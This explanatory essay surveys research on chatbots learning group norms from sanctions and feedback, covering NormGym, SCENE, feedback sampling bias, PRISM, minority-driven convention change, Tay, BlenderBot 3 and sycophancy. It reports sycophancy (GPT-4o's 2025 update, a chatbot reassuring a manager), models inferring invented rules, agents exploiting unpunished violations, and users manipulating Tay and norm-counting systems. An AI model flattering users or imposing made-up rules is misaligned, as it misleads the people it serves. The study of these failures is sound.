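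In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this skill *normative competence*. An agent has normative competence if it can notice a sanction, link it to the behaviour that prompted it, and act differently in future. A *sanction* is a group's way of showing that someone has broken a norm, and can be as mild as mockery or being left out.

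Each of these steps can fail. The chatbot might not realise that the hour of silence had anything to do with its message. If it does, it still has to work out what was wrong with the message, which named a tenant but was also long, had no greeting and arrived at six in the morning. Or it might find the right explanation and still name the next tenant.

The essay also gives a formal version. Let V be the average result an agent achieves across a range of communities, after subtracting the cost of any sanctions. The agent is competent to within ε if

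V(agent) ≥ V(agent that already knows each community's norms) − ε.

If a newcomer can only discover a norm by breaking it, ε can't be zero. An agent that also learns from other people's mistakes, or from what they all avoid doing, can get closer to zero. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell distinguish competence from *normative compliance*, which means keeping to the norms even when nobody would punish a violation. A competent agent could use its knowledge to work out which violations would go unpunished. Competence also doesn't settle whether a chatbot ought to follow a particular group's norm.

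### An early attempt with GPT-4

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could learn a group's norm from the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum such as $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

The simulated players in a group shared a policy that the assistant couldn't see. Selfish players offered nothing, for example, and altruistic ones offered the whole sum. The assistant started with a random policy and revised it as follows:

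1. The players played eight games with one another and two with the assistant.
2. A copy of GPT-4 read the record of these games and wrote the assistant a new policy in plain language.
3. Fresh copies of GPT-4 used that policy in the next round, without seeing the earlier games.

After a single revision, the assistant's offers closely matched the group's. When 80 per cent of the players were selfish and the rest altruistic, about 80 per cent of the 20 runs ended with a selfish policy and the others with an altruistic one. In each run the assistant adopted one policy, sometimes the minority's, so it reproduced the group's mixture only across runs.

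What the assistant learned didn't carry over well when the resource changed. After learning to make selfish offers in dollars, it had to divide grams of medicine instead, and its offers moved back towards an altruistic policy the researchers had given it as a default. The assistant also learned more slowly when altruistic players were rude, and its offers still didn't fully match theirs after five rounds.

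GPT-4's training data surely included a lot about selfishness and altruism, so the model may only have had to recognise which of the two was present. A test of learning needs a norm that can't have been in the training data.

### Why test with pointless rules?

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, divide a group's rules into important rules and *silly rules*. Important rules, such as a ban on violence, directly affect people's welfare. Groups also enforce silly rules, such as many dress codes, that don't. In the paper's simulations, silly rules made groups more robust. The paper also proves that groups with more silly rules do better if following them has no downside.

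Arbitrary or "silly" rules give members more chances to see whether the group still enforces its rules. Suppose a building forbids blocking the fire exit and also forbids putting the bins out before seven. Hardly anyone blocks the exit, so a new resident may never see how the neighbours react when someone does. But people put their bins out every week. If the neighbours always complain about early bins, the new resident can guess that they would object to a blocked exit too. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports that such rules also help artificial agents learn to enforce and obey norms by trial and error.

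Arbitrary norms also help experimenters tell whether a model learned a norm from the group. A model that starts every message with "gramblix" because its neighbours do must have learned this from them, whereas one that keeps quiet about a neighbour's leak may be applying tact from its training data. Pan and colleagues used the same method when they replaced the labels in their examples with meaningless symbols.

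### Fifty hidden norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into a simulated café whose customers follow one of 50 arbitrary norms. The norms cover where customers may go (for example, everyone must leave by the left door), when they may move (only on even-numbered turns), the shape of the queue (a zigzag, for instance), and who gets what (customers must fill the seats from right to left).

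Each test goes like this:

1. The model enters the café as a newcomer with two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. Most of the other customers know the norm, but at least one doesn't.
2. For 200 steps, the model sees a picture of the café and chooses whether to move or wait. After each choice it writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is.
3. Nothing stops a customer from breaking the norm, but a red cross then appears on whoever did. The model loses 20 points for each violation and gains 10 for each goal.
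4. The model keeps its final guess and goes through three new episodes in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen, such as a library. The shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm.

An episode counts as a *joint success* if the model reaches both goals without a single violation.

| | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
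| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four smaller open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| The best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol fails mostly because it hasn't worked out the norm. Joint success is a strict measure, since a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of behaving properly at each of 20 steps would avoid any violation only 54 per cent of the time. Even by this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90.7 per cent of the episodes when it knew the norm. If the residents care about names, they would do much better to tell the chatbot than to wait for it to notice.

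The human figure in the table is the best result among the people who tried each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, drawn from only 25 of the norms, so about four people attempted each one. The figure shows that people can solve the task, which is all Li and colleagues wanted to check, but a typical person may have done worse.

The models still learned much faster than conventional reinforcement learning. The researchers trained small networks from scratch, with a separate network for each norm and a million steps of practice for each. The better of two designs reached 12.7 per cent joint success. The penalties had mostly taught these networks to stand still, which was all they did in about a fifth of the café episodes. Opus 5 did far better after 200 steps with its weights fixed, though it already knew what doors and queues are.

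### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models' guesses improved quickly over roughly the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after watching others follow the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol once guessed that customers mustn't move within six squares of a customer from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other customers made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model revised its guess only when it received a penalty itself.

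Proper behaviour can be strong evidence. Suppose that customers with no rule to follow would use each of the café's three doors equally often. A newcomer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that everybody must use the left door, and otherwise expects no rule about doors. Then five customers in a row leave by the left door. The rule would make this certain, and without the rule its probability would be (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0041. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rule exists rises to

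0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0041) ≈ 0.71,

and the newcomer hasn't had to break anything. Watching helps less if the rule only forbids one door. Five customers who all avoid that door would raise the probability from 1 per cent to just 7 per cent. In that case, a single red cross on somebody else would be worth more than a long period of good behaviour.

The set-up probably exaggerates how much the models neglected other customers' violations. When the newcomer broke the norm, the prompt mentioned it in words, and the system kept a record of up to five earlier penalties. Another customer's violation appeared only as a red cross in the picture for one step, then dropped out of the record unless the model had mentioned it in its reasoning. This doesn't explain why the models learned so little from proper behaviour, which went on around them all the time. Most people who took the test reported relying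 on what they saw others do, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

Opus 5 also tended to infer too many rules. It often ended with four or more, of which 43 per cent were invented and 29 per cent repeated its instructions. For one norm, it correctly worked out how the queue should bend, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Such extra rules barely lower its score, because joint success counts only violations of the real norm. Similarly, a chatbot in the residents' chat might learn not to name tenants but also conclude, without evidence, that it should never post before noon.

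Li and colleagues tried to improve the performance of a small model, Qwen3 with four billion weights, by training it. In the most successful training, the model practised choosing permissible actions and judging whether other customers' actions were permissible. Its accuracy on these exercises rose from 40 to 70 per cent. In the full test, with norms it hadn't trained on, joint success rose from zero to 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 episodes). The model still learned almost nothing from watching others. Larger models might benefit more, but nobody has tested that in NormGym.

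### Copying the rule and everything else

People in a community also do things that no norm requires. In one NormGym test, every other customer had an extra habit, such as pausing after each step, that nobody enforced. GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every episode on six of the eight norms tested and never mistook the habit for the norm. The test was easy, though, because the model had already mastered these norms.

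In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found much more confusion. Their newcomer, a small Gemma 3 model, tries to answer difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by debating with two other models. These two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 norms include adding a smiley face, starting with "gramblix" and writing "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the 50 debates go on.

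The researchers first gave the newcomer a memory of its last ten debates, including its own messages and the replies. It largely failed to follow the norms, even with Claude Sonnet in place of the small model, and answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. The evidence it needed was in its context, but its instructions didn't suggest that there was a norm to find. It was instructed to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. A model with those instructions could easily take "No response" as a sign to be more persuasive.

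Wynn and colleagues then tried four designs for a *normative module*, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct edit | Rewrites the message to resemble the other models' past messages |
| Infer and edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares messages that got an answer with ones that didn't, then infers the norm and edits |
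| Theory of mind | Keeps separate guesses about what it and each of the other models believe the norm is, then combines them and edits |

All the methods helped, but unevenly. Direct editing, which never states a norm, did best on average and followed the norms 61 per cent of the time. Inferring the norm first worked 63 per cent of the time when Gemma 4 31B ran the module, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. Norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, were the easiest and were followed 61 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for norms that required using a word an exact number of times. Small differences in wording could also have a large effect. With direct editing, Qwen3 followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time and an equivalent rule about "zorbax" less than 2 per cent.

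Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs a distinct component for reasoning about norms. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the modules also had better instructions. Three of their four prompts mentioned a norm or criteria to find, and two of these suggested looking for things like required symbols or formatting. A memory-only newcomer with the same hints might have done better too. Hints alone aren't enough, though, since the models in NormGym were also told to look for a norm.

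In the more revealing experiment, the other models were given personal habits unrelated to the norm. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The theory-of-mind module identified this norm but inferred that every message must also contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Modules that followed the norm better generally copied more of these habits, though those that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer.

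Copying everything is a sensible way to get into the debate, since an unnecessary star does no harm and a missing lightning symbol means being shut out. But a newcomer that copies everything can't learn which habit matters. Suppose it has noticed four habits and knows that exactly one is the norm. If it leaves out two, the reply shows which pair contains the norm, and leaving out one of that pair next time identifies it. The newcomer risks a refusal each time, but afterwards it can drop the other three habits.

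Young children also copy pointless actions, but earlier research found that they do so less when copying has a drawback for them. To see whether the models would become more selective too, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and told the newcomer and its module about the limit. They gave the other models long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them would use up much of the space. The models' accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the modules. The researchers infer that the models kept copying and ran out of room for the norm and the answer. The fall was largest for the modules that had copied most before, which supports this explanation. However, the modules ran on fairly small models, so stronger ones might choose more carefully.

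### A group chat that complains in words

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, tested something much closer to the residents' chat. They placed each of six models in simulated group chats with three or four other members, all played by Gemini 3 Flash. Each group had a hidden norm. In one chat, for instance, members were supposed to respond to bad exam results with dark jokes instead of sympathy. The model could send a message, react to one or stay silent. If it broke the norm, the other members showed disapproval. Each model went through 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

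After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired its mistake within three turns in 84.3 per cent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7 per cent, and Mistral Medium 3.1, the weakest model, in 57.6 per cent. Across the models, the rate was 80.4 per cent when someone called out the mistake directly and 61.4 per cent when someone mocked it with a parody. Mockery may be harder to recognise as criticism because a parody of a message looks much like joining in. The remark about Mr Osei's photo would be hard to recognise for the same reason.

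The two strongest models may also have learned from watching other members. Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often others had demonstrated a norm before the model first broke it, and compared this with the share of the model's later actions that broke it again. More demonstrations went with fewer later violations for Opus 4.7 (rank correlation −0.33) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24), but the correlation was close to zero for the other four models. These correlations could also arise without learning, because a model whose usual manner already suits a norm will probably break it late, after many demonstrations, and seldom break it again.

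The models' usual manner had a large effect. The norms came in opposing pairs, so a habit that helped in one group would cause trouble in another.

| Norm | Compliance | Opposite norm | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal address | 99% | Formal address | 64% |
| Written replies with substance | 97% | Brief reactions | 83% |
| Full answers | 91% | Concise answers | 82% |

A model that calls everyone by their first name will seem socially skilled in an informal group even if it has noticed nothing about the group. The 64 per cent result for formal groups is better evidence of what the models could pick up, because in those groups they had to depart from their default.

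SCENE's results are more favourable than those of the other two studies, and better models don't explain the gap. SCENE tested Opus 4.7, which is older than the Opus 5 that failed almost half of the NormGym episodes, and both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. One difference is that SCENE's norms are familiar. Models have been trained on many chats in which friends joke about bad news or address one another formally, so a model only has to recognise which kind of group it has joined, much as GPT-4 did with selfish and altruistic players. Real groups have many norms like this, which makes SCENE more realistic as well as easier. *LoSoNA* (2026) uses similar norms but removes the sanctions, so a model has to infer the norm from a past conversation before replying to the last message in it.

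Sanctions in a chat also give a model more information. A reply like "We don't do sympathy here" identifies the mistake, whereas after a red cross or "No response" the model has to work out what it did wrong. Real sanctions can still be harder to interpret than any of these. Residents who dislike a message may say nothing for days, complain about it somewhere else or disagree about whether it broke a rule, and the few who do speak up may not represent the rest of the building's residents.

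NormGym and SCENE differ most in what they count as success. NormGym requires a model to apply the norm in new situations without a single mistake. SCENE counts an apology, a retraction, a change of tone or any other way of backing down as a repair, and a model can do any of these without knowing what it did wrong. If the residents' chatbot answers the joke about the photo with "Sorry, that was badly put", it has made a repair, even if it names Mrs Hill the next time a pipe bursts.

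## What goes wrong when the teachers are few or unrepresentative?

Suppose a chatbot in a residents' group chat announces that the lift has broken down again and jokes about everybody getting fit on the stairs, and 30 per cent of the building objects to the joke. The chatbot has no access to that figure, only to the reactions of the people who answer. These can mislead it through chance, selection, repetition or absence. More feedback reduces errors from chance but does little about the other three problems.

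### Four ways to misjudge a building

If five residents picked at random react, the probability that none of them objects is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. The probability that at least three of them object is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

About a third of the time, the chatbot would infer either that nobody minds the joke or that most people do. With 50 randomly chosen residents, the chance that most of them object falls to about 0.1 per cent.

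*Selection* is harder to fix. Suppose an estate has 300 objectors among its 1,000 residents, and 40 per cent of the objectors react to the joke but only 10 per cent of the others do. Then 120 objectors and 70 others react, so objectors supply 63 per cent of the feedback. That share would be the same on an estate ten times the size. Objectors can also be under-represented. If they are only a quarter as likely to react as their neighbours, perhaps because they don't want to seem humourless, they supply about 10 per cent of the feedback.

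If a chatbot had data showing that objectors were four times as likely to speak up, it could count each objection as a quarter of a response and get back to 30 per cent, but it usually won't have that data. Asking randomly chosen people works better, provided they answer. Fifty such answers would normally put the estimate within 13 points of the truth, whereas the estimate from the 190 volunteers is 33 points off.

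*Repetition* makes a few people look like a crowd. Suppose five residents send ten messages each, and the correlation between messages from the same person is 0.8. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent messages that would carry as much information:

50 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.8) = 50 / 8.2 ≈ 6.

If the five residents kept writing for ever, the figure would never exceed 5 / 0.8 = 6.25.

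The last problem is *absence*, meaning that some of the people a chatbot affects never talk to it. Suppose 80 of a building's 100 residents use the group chat, and 16 of them object to the joke. Of the 20 who don't use it, 14 object, perhaps because they are older and can't manage the stairs. The true share is 30 per cent, but the chatbot would estimate 20 per cent even if every user of the chat reacted honestly. Those reactions establish only that the share lies between 16 per cent, if nobody outside the chat objects, and 36 per cent, if everybody outside it does. To narrow that range, somebody has to ask the residents who don't use the chat.

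### What a prior can and can't fix

A chatbot can guard against flukes by starting from what it knows about other buildings. Suppose experience elsewhere suggests that 30 per cent of people object to such jokes, and the chatbot gives this prior as much weight as 20 reactions. If four of the first five residents object, its estimate becomes

(0.3 × 20 + 4) / (20 + 5) = 10 / 25 = 40 per cent,

instead of the 80 per cent that the five reactions suggest on their own.

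The prior works only if the chatbot also allows for repeated messages from the same person. If those four residents object ten times each and the fifth approves ten times, treating all 50 messages as independent brings the estimate to 66 per cent, while treating them as equivalent to six independent messages brings it to 42 per cent. The prior does not protect against selection bias for long, because the estimate will still drift towards 63 per cent as volunteers give more feedback.

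This caution also makes the chatbot slow to learn a local norm that really is unusual. In some buildings 80 per cent of people do object, perhaps because a neighbour recently fell on the stairs. With objections arriving at that rate, the chatbot would need about 14 reactions before its estimate passed 50 per cent, and about 80 before it reached 70 per cent. A small building may never supply that many. Better analysis of the first five reactions wouldn't help, because four objections out of five look the same whether they come from a fluke or from a real local norm. The same delay affects a minority whose views differ from what the prior predicts.

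The prior should count for less if buildings vary widely, because the 30 per cent figure is then weaker evidence about this one. If the prior has the weight of two reactions instead of 20, the estimate after four objections out of five is 66 per cent. Some lessons carry over from one person to another, as the gains on shared criteria in the 30-person study suggest, so a chatbot needn't distrust everything a few people teach it. Even a correct estimate of the share doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. If the joke mildly amuses 70 people and upsets 30, leaving it out may still be right.

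### Who gives feedback?

The prior also has to come from people, as do the ratings that model developers collect from users. Users rarely give such ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 software developers who used a tool called Cider Chat over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent, and in about 2 per cent of their conversations.

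People who click may differ from people who don't, but there are few good measurements of how. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, calls the raters "a self-selected subset" and warns that they may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly. If so, ratings would make users look more divided than they are. None of these studies measured whether objectors speak up four times as often as other people, so that number is only an illustration.

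The way a product asks for feedback can also affect who gives it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), evaluators at eBay found some feedback forms "transactional" and "corporate". Forms often didn't mention what the user would gain. For example, "Your feedback will help improve the model" describes a benefit to the company. A request for "helpful feedback" can also suggest that other kinds aren't welcome.

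Research on these barriers also has a sampling problem. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews with 16 people about the obstacles to giving a chatbot good feedback. Its list of barriers came from 11 experienced users, and interviews with five inexperienced users, including teachers and retired people, tested whether the list generalised. Five people are too few to show much about everyone who finds chatbots difficult.

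Developers can pay people instead of waiting for volunteers. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. Almost all the projects relied on crowdworkers, and in at least 13 the researchers did some of the work, such as writing examples or evaluating the results. Arzberger and colleagues discuss the resulting "tyranny of the crowd worker". Payment removes the advantage of people with strong feelings about a particular reply, but it selects for the kind of people who sign up for such work.

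### When a few people choose for everyone

A much broader attempt is PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), they held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023, many on values or controversial subjects. They included British and American samples of 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM as a whole still skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. It links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Few datasets have the features that research on personalisation needs, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which returned to PRISM for its own experiments.

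The participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their values, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54. An unrepresentative panel may therefore do little harm when it judges fluency, but much more when it judges answers about politics or religion.

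Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a small panel picks one model for everyone:

1. They drew a panel from the American or British sample. Some panels were random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.
2. The panel "chose" the model with the highest average rating among its members.
3. The researchers calculated how well that model suited the whole population and the people the panel had left out.
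4. They repeated this for many random panels of each kind.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Panels from a single group tended to make people outside the group worse off. In the American sample, models chosen by panels of 100 white people suited the whole population at least as well, on average, as models chosen by representative panels of the same size. But they left non-white people worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

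Better sampling has a limit, however. When American participants saw the most popular model beside up to three others, they picked it 45 per cent of the time. That is well above the 25 per cent expected from a random choice among four, but they still preferred another model more than half the time.

The ratings also differed by region. Mistral 7B, for example, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Some of these shifts could be chance, because random samples of 100 people also changed the order of the leading models. The experiment is also about choosing a finished model, whereas a chatbot that learns in context can give different people different answers.

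### Separate examples for groups that disagree

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, tried giving a model different examples for different groups, without changing its weights. They recruited 544 Americans in four groups, defined by party (Democrat or Republican) and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. Participants rated how appropriate responses were to difficult questions from PRISM.

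The ordinary method picks examples by their similarity to the new question, as Han did with Llama 2. Spica also considers two features of the group's ratings. *Stability* is higher when members agree with one another about a response. It is the negative of the variance, so ratings of 5 and 5 give 0, while ratings of 5 and 1 give −4. *Contrast* is higher when each person rates some responses much more highly than others, which shows that the person cares how the model answers. Spica ranks past questions by

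score = w₁ × distance from the new question + w₂ × stability + w₃ × contrast + c,

where a lower score means a better example. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each group, so that the chosen examples would predict its preferences as well as possible.

Another 120 people rated the resulting answers on a five-point scale. The table shows how much higher or lower each group rated adapted answers than ordinary GPT-4o answers.

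| Group | Examples chosen by similarity | Spica |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

With similarity alone, the answers got better for Democrats and worse for Republicans, even though each group had supplied its own examples. Spica's answers were slightly better than the ordinary ones for all four groups, though somewhat worse for non-religious Democrats than with similarity alone. These effects are tiny, and only the improvement for non-religious Republicans over the similarity method was statistically significant, just barely (p = 0.044). A small Llama 3 model hardly improved.

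Spica also differed from the ordinary method by showing the model a disliked response beside each liked one. Some of the benefit may have come from that contrast rather than from choosing better questions. The measure of agreement is weak too, because the researchers guaranteed only two ratings per group for each item. If a group is split 70 to 30 on a yes-or-no question, two random members will still agree 58 per cent of the time.

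When Chen and colleagues pooled the four groups into one, Spica did slightly worse than similarity alone. They suggest this was because the combined group had few consistent norms. Combining feedback from people who disagree can thus remove the information a model needs to serve any of them.

### How a stubborn minority can change the rule

In the cases so far, the chatbot misjudged a norm that stayed fixed. In a group whose members all learn from one another, a few determined members can change the norm itself. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in groups made up entirely of language models.

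In each round, two agents met and each named a letter, Q or M. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Most agents' memories held only their last five meetings, and no agent had information that it belonged to a larger group. The researchers started with a group in which every agent's memory contained only the same letter. They then replaced some agents with "committed" ones that always named the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could switch the whole group to that letter.

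| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |

The share needed ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, a majority. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25 per cent. The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any pressure. A single Llama 3.1 agent with no memory named M only 50.8 per cent of the time, too close to even to count as a preference. But all 40 groups of these agents that started from scratch settled on M, so testing one agent wouldn't have revealed which way the group would go.

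Minorities can win partly because the agents have short memories. If a quarter of the agents are committed, about 10 per cent of the ordinary ones will, by chance, have met committed agents in at least three of their last five meetings. If those ordinary agents switch, they start to convert others, while the committed agents never switch. A misjudgement that would be temporary for one chatbot therefore becomes a lasting change in the group.

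A minority's influence depends on its position in the network as well as its size. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents that followed the response patterns of four models, including GPT-4o. In the most uneven network, a few agents had many contacts and most had only a handful. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention there was 3 per cent when they had the most contacts, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest. The best-connected agents, like a neighbour who answers every message in the residents' chat, had about 12 times as many contacts as the least connected and so took part in about 12 times as many exchanges.

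In these experiments, the agents chose between two equally good words, and their only goal was to match each other. Giving up Q for M harms nobody, but the rule against naming tenants protects people such as Mr Osei, so a model might be less likely to drop it. The models are also old by now, and no humans took part. Still, anyone can open a dozen accounts, so a system that learns norms by counting the accounts that support them is easy to attack.

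### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users who had exploited a vulnerability. Some users had got Tay to post abuse by telling it to repeat their words, which involves no learning. Microsoft didn't explain in its apology what Tay had learned from users or how, so this famous case is limited evidence about live learning.

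Meta left a much better record when it put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. According to Meta's technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company planned to train the model on this feedback later, "in successive large batches", rather than straight away. The delay gave researchers time to look for hostile users first.

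Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of finding them. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from 200 examples, which simulated users had labelled as safe or unsafe. When all the users were honest, the classifier's error rate was 4 per cent. When half of them were trolls who reversed 80 per cent of their labels, it was 31 per cent. The most successful filter worked like this:

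1. Divide the examples into several parts. Train a classifier on all but one part, and have it predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen. Repeat this for every part.
2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions, and remove users who disagree too often.
3. Among the users who remain, remove individual labels that disagree.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

This reduced the error rate to 12 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when the researchers removed exactly the trolls' bad examples. Removing suspicious labels one at a time, without considering who had written them, reduced it only to 19 per cent. Trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly, so a user's record helps to identify them.

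The filter failed against subtler trolls, who posted only disguised abuse and labelled all of it safe. It raised the error rate from 21 per cent, the rate with no filter, to 28 per cent. Another filter, which removed whole users rather than individual labels, raised it to 38 per cent.

With real users, filtering made less difference. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3. They classed roughly 30 per cent of participants as adversarial or toxic, using a somewhat arbitrary threshold for how many messages a safety classifier flagged. About 31 per cent of all users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users liked 1.5 per cent of the chatbot's messages in adversarial conversations and 2.6 per cent in ordinary ones, so hostile users had disproportionately little influence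 on the ratings.

Much of their feedback also seemed sincere. Crowdworkers agreed that 81 per cent of the messages users had liked in adversarial conversations were good, and 92 per cent in ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it matched the crowdworkers' labels 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing users who disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0 per cent. A reward model trained on about 23,000 labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8 per cent, although users had supplied about 94,000. But the test consisted of crowdworkers' labels, so it favoured the model trained on more of them and can't show which model better reflected what users wanted.

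The researchers then used a reward model trained on both kinds of feedback, plus existing safety data, to label the chatbot's past messages as good or bad. Training on these labels produced BlenderBot 3x. Evaluators rated 94.4 per cent of its replies good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original. Users therefore helped change the weights, but only through the reward model, which also reflected the judgments of paid crowdworkers.

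This didn't make the chatbot safer with hostile users. A smaller version gave safe replies in 64 per cent of the most adversarial conversations before training on the good and bad labels, and in 60 per cent afterwards. The share rose to 99.6 per cent when the researchers added examples in which the chatbot answered an unsafe message by calling the subject sensitive and suggesting another. They also trained it not to use that reply in ordinary conversations.

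Filtering by disagreement has another drawback, which these tests didn't measure. The filter removes people whose judgments differ from what a model has learned from everybody else, and some of those people aren't trolls. If the residents who can't manage the stairs are the only ones who dislike jokes about them, their thumbs-down will keep contradicting the model's predictions, and the filter may discard the objections that are most important for the chatbot to learn from.

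## When does adapting to a person become flattering them?

Suppose the manager of a block of flats emails every tenant to complain that Mr Osei kept the plumber waiting for a week. Mr Osei is upset, and she asks her chatbot whether she was wrong to send it. The chatbot, which has learned that she likes short, warm answers, replies, "You were looking after your building, and anyone would have been frustrated." She gives the reply a thumbs-up.

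Her approval shows that she liked the reply, but says little about whether it was right. A chatbot that learns from one person has the smallest possible panel of teachers, and Mr Osei isn't on it. Suppose she would approve of reassurance 90 per cent of the time if she had done nothing wrong, and 80 per cent of the time if she had. If both were equally likely beforehand, her thumbs-up raises the probability that she was in the right only to

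0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

People don't always reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared answers people preferred with the ones they rejected in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In most pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on models' answers, the two were equally agreeable. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that an automated grader judged invalid, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. How much people reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they think they are judging.

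Collecting feedback from more people doesn't prevent flattery if they all like being agreed with. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged this. In an explanation quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI mentioned changes meant to make better use of user feedback, including an extra reward signal. Those changes affected the model's weights, but a chatbot that treats approval as its goal can also become sycophantic within a single conversation.

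### Agreement, viewpoint and style

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of flattery. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive support for a person's good opinion of themselves, such as telling the manager that she did nothing wrong. *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of a person's viewpoint. If she asks about rent control and the chatbot discusses only what it costs landlords, it has adopted her viewpoint without praising her or endorsing anything she said.

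A model can give someone short, warm answers without flattering them, because they are the authority on the style they like. It can also legitimately adapt the content to the person. For example, advice on fire doors should be different for someone who runs a block of flats and someone who owns a cottage.

Both definitions depend on the word "excessive", which is hard to measure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) makes it more precise with ten rules. In the main example, a team lead wants to complain about a colleague who missed a deadline, and suspects that the delay was deliberate. If the lead only insists that the model take their side, the model should keep saying that nothing proves intent. If the lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate, the model should change its view, and refusing also counts as a failure. In both cases,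 the model should acknowledge the lead's frustration.

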